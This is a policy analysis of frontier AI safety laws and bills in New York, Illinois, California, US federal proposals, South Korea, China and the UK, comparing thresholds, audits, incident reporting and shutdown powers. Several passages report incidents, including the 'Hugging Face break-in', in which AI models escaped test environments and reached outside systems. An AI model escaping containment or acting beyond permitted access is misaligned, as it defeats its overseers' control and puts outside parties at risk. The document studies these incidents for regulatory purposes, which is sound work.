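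New York also puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. This requirement resembles a licence, although the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. It is mainly useful because the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the law covers them.

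The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. A demanding office could therefore get more information from them than California does. But the power concerns reporting and publication, so it would be hard to use to set a minimum standard for tests.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A company that knows its status under one of these laws will therefore usually know it under the other two. Illinois also bars local governments from regulating AI.

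The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the law, also gives the later date for transparency reports. *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, says that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its safety framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

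The Illinois audit is narrower than the one California considered in SB 1047. The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own plan, while an auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether it met duties in the statute, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

Still, the audit should catch things that publication alone would miss. If Larkspur reports two weeks of attacks by outside testers when it allowed only one, an Illinois auditor who sees the unredacted records could find out, whereas in California people outside the company might never know.

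| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 | Any AI model above 10^26 and $100m of compute; some distilled models | As in California | As in California |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500m | More than $100m spent on compute for frontier models | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m |
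| Testing | Follow own published plan | Test for unreasonable risk, keep repeatable records, do not deploy if risk is unreasonable | Follow own plan, described in detail | Follow own published plan |
| Independent audit | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
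| In force | January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a company follows its SB 53 framework would presumably count. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

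Lawmakers relaxed one of the auditor independence rules before passing the bill. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who hopes to join the company afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors. California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable tests. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

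A company's main legal incentive to pay for an audit is that it might help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under an early version, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but a lax certifier could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

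Lawmakers also dropped a proposed state commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the final law, applicants propose their own methods and the agency judges whether they are qualified. The agency originally had until 2028 to publish its criteria, but on September 18 Newsom ordered it to publish them by May 1, 2027, and to open the register of auditors that year.

### The November 2026 recommendations

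The same order asked the agency and outside experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16, 2026. It recommends that the state set the basic standards for safety, security and transparency, which companies now set themselves.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into tests, continually assess models with enough access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the company would have to prove that it complied. If it could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further developing its models.

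The report also addresses auditors' dependence on AI companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that under the proposals the state could revoke auditors' licences, and might assign evaluations to them so that companies no longer choose who tests their models. Assigning evaluations would address the pressure more directly than a rule about fees, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still fear losing a client.

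Other recommendations would close gaps in SB 53. Companies would have two days to report most incidents, down from 15, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, subject to later court review. It could also cap the share of computing power that a company lets AI systems use for AI research.

Descriptions of the plan differ on which companies it would cover. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin and UA.News describe rules for large developers of frontier models. Lawmakers will have to settle this, and if they reuse SB 53's definitions, a company below either the compute threshold or the revenue test would be exempt from the new standards too.

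None of this was law when Wiblin wrote on December 4, 2026. The legislature returns on December 7, when members can start introducing bills. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He has also spoken in favour of standards and independent verification, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research.

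A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin also warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading company in depth.

### The argument over transparency

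Supporters of requiring transparency first could reasonably say in 2025 that nobody knew which tests to require. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic had likewise argued in 2024 that governments and companies should try different approaches to third-party testing to learn what worked before the law required it, as Anthropic expected it eventually would. A law that made companies publish their methods would let outsiders compare them and give the state material for later standards.

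California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law turns these voluntary promises into legal ones, so a company that wants to abandon a safety practice in its framework has to say so publicly and give a reason.

However, making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less, because a detailed framework creates more ways to break the law than a vague one. New York's requirement for detail reduces this problem, but only a minimum standard would remove it. Wiblin similarly criticizes the present rules for letting each company set its own standards.

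Some early supporters of SB 53, including Anthropic, now want stricter rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to go "beyond transparency". He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that governments be able to block the release of models that fail. This is in some ways stricter than SB 1047, under which developers would have tested their own models. Newsom has moved in the same direction since he vetoed that bill.

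Their change of mind does not prove that starting with transparency was a mistake, since its defenders had always expected stronger rules to follow. But it is hard to show that the disclosures produced the evidence for those rules. California's first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027, and New York's is not due until 2028. The governor's office justified the November recommendations largely by citing incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Companies disclosed the best-known of these incidents publicly.

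Developers, by contrast, complain that every state can add its own requirements. So far the burden seems fairly small, because the three laws share most of their definitions and a company can use much the same framework for all of them. If California adopts its own safety standards and licenses its own evaluators, the burden will no longer be small. A developer might then need one assessment for California and a separate compliance audit for Illinois, unless each state accepted the other's review.

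## How would US federal measures and bills since 2025 build the chain?

A single federal law could spare developers from meeting several sets of state rules. Congress had not passed one by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and none appears to have become law by early December. Three bills are pending, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of a fourth. The executive branch has acted twice without Congress, through an export rule and a programme of voluntary tests.

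### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly limited how many advanced chips companies could sell to most countries, but it also placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt.

Executive Order 14110 had used the same compute threshold to trigger reports to the government. Under the rule, a developer would often have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold abroad, regardless of any test results.

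Compute is a practical test for this purpose because a developer can tell from its training records whether a file is controlled before the file leaves the country. But a licence is more burdensome than a report, so the rule fits less well with Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure should have light consequences. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked.

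The government has since used export controls against two Anthropic models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions halted access to the models on June 12, 2026. The government lifted them on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

### The 2026 executive order on voluntary testing

In May 2026, President Trump's advisers were divided over a planned executive order on AI, which the White House pulled shortly before he was due to sign it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, favoured little or no regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily let the government preview new models.

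The administration's later order is closest to Wiles's position. It provides for voluntary testing of frontier models, sets no compute threshold, and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define which models it covers.

This lets the director include a model based on its capabilities, such as hacking, and change the definition without Congress. A company cannot tell from the order whether its model is included. This uncertainty would be a serious fault in a law with fines, but it matters less here because companies can refuse to take part. The greater weakness is that a company expecting bad results can opt out. Companies that do take part must still meet their duties under state law.

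### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of AI systems in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system is general-purpose and regardless of the developer's revenue.

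The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every covered developer would have to take part. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or hostile states, and would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. A developer that did not take part could not release its model, even as a free download. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set only maximum fines.

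However, the bill does not require models to pass the tests. If the department found that a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it could recommend ways to contain the model, but a developer that had cooperated with the tests could still release it.

The sponsors mainly want evidence for future laws. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for controlling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

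The bill does not override state laws, so developers would have to comply with both. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as its latest action.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's definitions of foundation model and frontier model almost word for word. A copy on Trahan's website gives the compute threshold as 10 × 26, evidently a typo, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10^26.

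The bill has three tiers of developer, and companies in the higher tiers also owe the duties of those below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; have a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
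| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed independent verifier assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under California's law. But a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a company with the same spending and no sales would still avoid the heavier duties. Companies would check their status every month, so a fast-growing one could move up a tier before the next calendar year.

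The bill would also stop large developers from setting all their own standards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer's verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

The verifier would have to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This could mean comparing faster drug discovery with a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent verifiers might well reach opposite conclusions.

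The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that response was enough. The bill would fine a company for refusing access or failing to respond, but it does not expressly penalise one that leaves a problem unfixed. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the licensing regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

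A verifier could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give it a reason to be strict. But the company would choose its own verifier, and injured people could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The minimum harm would be the same as in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

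Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, receives a provisional order on March 1. It must follow the order's directions to stop using the model, and has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. The provisional order expires by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

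Larkspur could normally challenge the order in court only once it was final. The company could be fined up to $10 million a day for disobeying, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still impose an export ban like the one in June on other grounds.

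The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own use of it.

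This restriction on states covers AI models of every size, while the bill's own duties apply only above a compute threshold. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, the federal law would not require it to publish its tests for catastrophic risk, and a state could not require it to do so either. The Under Secretary could not extend the duty to such a model, because the bill allows the official to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

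### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill on shutdowns, in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and it has no threshold in FLOP. As with California's SB 1047, the amount of compute needed to reach that cost would rise as prices fell, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year.

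The duties fall on companies that offer such a system to others through an online service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Only revenue from the system counts, so a retailer with $40 billion in sales would be exempt if its AI model earned $20 million. A cloud company could be covered for selling access to a model that another company had trained.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would enforce these rules and could order a shutdown after an incident.

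The threshold for intervention is lower than in the FRONTIER Act. Unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage is enough, as is a loss of control that harms nobody. But the agency must find that an incident has already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows action against an imminent risk.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it could be hard to apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where models escaped from a test. The agency could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the models reached another company's systems.

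The bill does not require anyone to evaluate a model, so a company could build a reliable off switch without knowing when it might need one. The bill leaves state AI laws in place but exempts the information companies give the agency from state open-records laws. Like the other two bills, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft bill

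On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Anthropic based the draft on the policy framework it published in June and summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The draft's compute threshold for large developers appears to be 10^25, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models above this threshold as frontier systems.

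Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developers and their models. CNA reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

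To suspend a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

The draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would rule out the emergency shutdown power proposed in California in November.

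| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any AI system | Foundation models | Any AI system offered as an online service | Frontier models |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26; revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | More than $100m of compute and at least $500m in revenue from the system | Reportedly 10^25 |
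| Evaluation | By the Energy Department | By licensed verifiers for the largest developers | None | By registered evaluators |
| Who can stop a model | Energy Department, only if the developer does not take part | Secretary of Commerce | Homeland Security, after an incident | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| State laws | Not overridden | Overridden in three areas | Overridden only on open records | Overridden in three areas, and on suspending models |
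| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently still in committee | Apparently still in committee | Apparently still in committee | Not introduced; Anthropic revising it |

### Would the lower threshold catch start-ups?

Sacks objected the day after the draft leaked. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he also argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

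Sacks is probably right about the direction. If compute prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^25 operations will cost about $2.6 million by mid-2028, a quarter of Clark's 2024 estimate. Many start-ups could afford that. If the draft has no separate test of company size, those start-ups would have the same duties as Anthropic.

But his comparison overstates how far the threshold is from the frontier, since Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare start-ups but would also leave out some models the draft is meant to cover. A spending test like the FRONTIER Act's would protect small companies more precisely.

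Anthropic does not seem to have answered Sacks directly. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to what he called the four main criticisms of the draft, and the compute threshold was not among them. His reply appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### Would the duties be too weak?

Safety advocates were more concerned about the duties than about who would owe them. The draft does not set standards for evaluators or require them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Cimino largely conceded the point, replying that Anthropic was working on requirements for evaluators and on ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. The FRONTIER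 Act already has a licensing system that Anthropic could have copied.

The sharpest dispute is over the power to block a model. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

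Cimino defended the use of a court as protection against abuse. He compared it to the urgent court orders officials can seek over dangerous workplaces, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because a workplace accident is limited, whereas losing control of an advanced model might be irreversible. He would have officials stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

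Anthropic has some reason to distrust officials, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and the export restrictions followed in June. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that limits on the executive might make sense for someone who expected a president to misuse these powers.

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and written findings offer some protection, but a provisional order could last 45 days before a court reviewed it, more than twice as long as the June suspension. Congress could let a judge review an order within days of its taking effect, which would still allow the government to act before an irreversible accident.

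Mowshowitz also objected to the level of harm required. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and did not cause $1 billion in damage. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He pointed out that companies would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems, and that a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The draft would therefore probably have brought the Hugging Face incident to the government's attention, even if it did not justify blocking the model.

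Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall and said it was more than other leading laboratories had offered. He preferred parts of it, including the rules on evaluators' access to information, to the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

### Should federal rules replace state laws?

The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as safe. Since it would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law displacing state protections should at least be able to change with the technology.

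Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that Anthropic should stick to its June framework, in which it said Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He considered the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

Cimino said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and people's ability to sue under state common law.

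Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay quoted by thezvi. He wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. To match that position, Anthropic would have to remove most of the draft's restrictions on state law, because even with clearer wording, states still could not require stronger disclosures or audits.

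## How have South Korea, China, the United Kingdom and others approached the same problem?

South Korea adopted the US threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers have safety duties only if their system also meets two other conditions. China regulates AI services that reach the public, regardless of model size. The United Kingdom tests powerful models with their developers' consent, and Japan's law mainly promotes AI.

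### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the Act's overall design to the EU, and its rules for the most powerful systems partly to California's SB 1047. When the Act took effect, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 had been in force for three weeks. Officials still described South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

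Article 32 of the Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change the number without going back to the legislature. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet three conditions:

- its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

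This class is wider than California's in one respect, because the decree covers AI systems in general. Under the Act's broad definition, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system need only infer results such as predictions or recommendations, with some autonomy and adaptability. A specialised biological model could therefore qualify in Korea even if it was too narrow to be general-purpose in the EU. The compute threshold would still exclude most such models today. Even the largest version of ESM3, a family of protein-design models, probably used only about a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

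The other two conditions make the class narrower and harder to predict. Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, releases its model, trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations, when its competitors already have much better ones. The model is a frontier model in California, and in the EU it is at about ten times the threshold, so Larkspur would struggle to rebut the presumption. In Korea, Larkspur could argue that the model is no longer state of the art and that Article 32 does not apply, even if the model has every capability that worried officials a year earlier.

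A system below the compute threshold is outside the class, however dangerous it is. The September 2025 drafts may have been more flexible. In one passage, Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes them as also covering systems "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Park does not mention any such designation when describing the final decree.

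### Has any system qualified?

The Korea Herald reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Park agrees that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that two US models had exceeded it, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. Park calls such figures speculative.

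The government and Epoch AI could both be right. GPT-4.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by January 2026, so officials might have decided it was not state of the art. They might also have been unwilling to rely on outside estimates. No later report appears to name a system that qualifies.

The class could stay nearly empty even as models improve, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the compute threshold.

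### What a Korean developer must do and submit

Article 32 requires the developer of a qualifying system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the ministry. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the steps in more detail.

1. Identify the risks. The developer looks for errors, bias, security weaknesses, systemic risks and possible misuse, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests. It updates this work every quarter.

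2. Assess them. People from several disciplines judge how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. They must be independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams.

3. Reduce them. The developer deals with the most severe and likely risks first, and greater risks need approval through a stricter process. It then repeats the assessment to check that the measures worked.

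4. Prepare for incidents. A dedicated team monitors the system for warning signs and follows written procedures when something goes wrong. Incidents include a loss of control, a major malfunction and the exposure of personal data.

Suppose Larkspur determines on March 1, 2027 that one of its systems qualifies. It has until June 1 to submit documentation of its risk management and incident response. If it learns of a safety incident on July 10, it must notify the ministry by July 11. Assuming the later deadlines also run from the day it learned of the incident, it must submit an initial response report by July 17 and a resolution report by July 25. If it modifies the system on September 1 in a way that increases the risk, it must make another submission by October 1.

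These duties go further than SB 53 in some ways. California lets a developer choose its own procedure, whereas Korea prescribes one and requires the developer to send the results to the state. But neither Park nor Eichen mentions a compulsory outside evaluation or a minimum score for systems. Much of the detail comes from the ministry's non-binding guidelines, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* dates to the day the law took effect.

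The timing is another weakness. The three months start when the developer determines that its system qualifies, and Eichen mentions no duty to delay release until the ministry has the documents. A company could therefore release a system first and report on it later.

A company that substantially changes someone else's system can become responsible for it too. Eichen's examples include fine-tuning that alters the system's risks and connecting it to an AI system in a sensitive area such as healthcare.

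### Light penalties and a grace period

Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,300, and the ministry can impose one only if a company ignores a corrective order. The cap is about a fiftieth of California's maximum and roughly 0.02% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, based on Clark's 2024 estimate. A large developer is more likely to worry about a public dispute with the ministry than about the fine.

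The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says the ministry will also generally defer investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The Korea Herald reports that the government may extend this period, depending on international standards and market conditions. Eichen notes that the ministry can still order a company to correct a breach in the meantime.

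If any systems qualify, they will probably be foreign, so the ministry needs a contact in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several tests, such as annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) or an average of a million daily users in Korea.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the Act's compute thresholds "blunt" and objects that the Act makes companies report on procedures when it should oversee performance. The first objection is weaker now that the decree sets criteria besides compute. The second still holds, because a developer could follow every procedure and file every report without showing that its system had passed a test.

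### Smaller models in sensitive uses

Korea regulates some smaller models as high-impact AI, a separate class that is defined by use and has no compute threshold. The Act lists ten areas, including medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and school assessment. A company that offers a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results where technically feasible, protect users and arrange human oversight.

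In practice, this class is small as well. The ministry's guidelines generally exclude a system if a person with proper authority genuinely reviews its output and makes the final decision. In January the government said no domestic service was in the class, though highly automated vehicles could be in future. By September companies had asked the ministry to confirm the status of only about ten systems, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026), a report in a Seoul daily newspaper. The ministry is revising the guidelines to make the criteria more specific and aims to finish in January 2027.

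Park's main criticism is that the rules protect the wrong people. If a company sells hiring software to an employer, the Act's "user" is the employer, so the seller owes most of its duties to the employer and few to the job applicants the software might reject unfairly.

### China: services that can influence the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures set no minimum number of users for either criterion, and both readily cover a public chatbot.

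The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally. A small model in a popular app can therefore require an assessment when a far larger model in a laboratory does not. Training compute would be a poor trigger for these assessments, because officials are mainly concerned with the content a service provides to the public.

A Chinese technical document from February 2024, later the basis of a national standard, describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

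This gives Chinese companies a definite pass mark, which the EU's Code of Practice and the US state laws do not. But the test mostly measures what a model will write, so a model could pass easily and still be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. The procedure works at scale, since 302 services had completed their filings by the end of 2024.

Park lists four sets of Chinese rules from 2021 to 2025, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. All four apply to types of service or content, and none uses training compute as a trigger. A draft AI law that scholars proposed in March 2024 would place foundation models under stricter supervision if their computing power, parameters or number of users reached a certain level, but it does not specify that level. Park thinks the draft is unlikely to be adopted.

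A Chinese government-backed framework from September 2025 suggests grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The framework is not binding and sets no FLOP threshold. It is unclear whether any Chinese standard from 2026 sets one.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

UK law does not define a separate class of powerful AI models. In its 2023 white paper, quoted by Park, the government wrote that it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies", and it left existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields. In February 2024 it considered an exception for highly capable general-purpose systems, and suggested that any future binding rules could use both training compute and capability benchmarks to decide which systems to cover.

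The next government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still described the country's rules for these models as emerging and non-statutory.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models. Its staff choose which models to examine, agree on access with the developer and run their own tests. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its US counterpart published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

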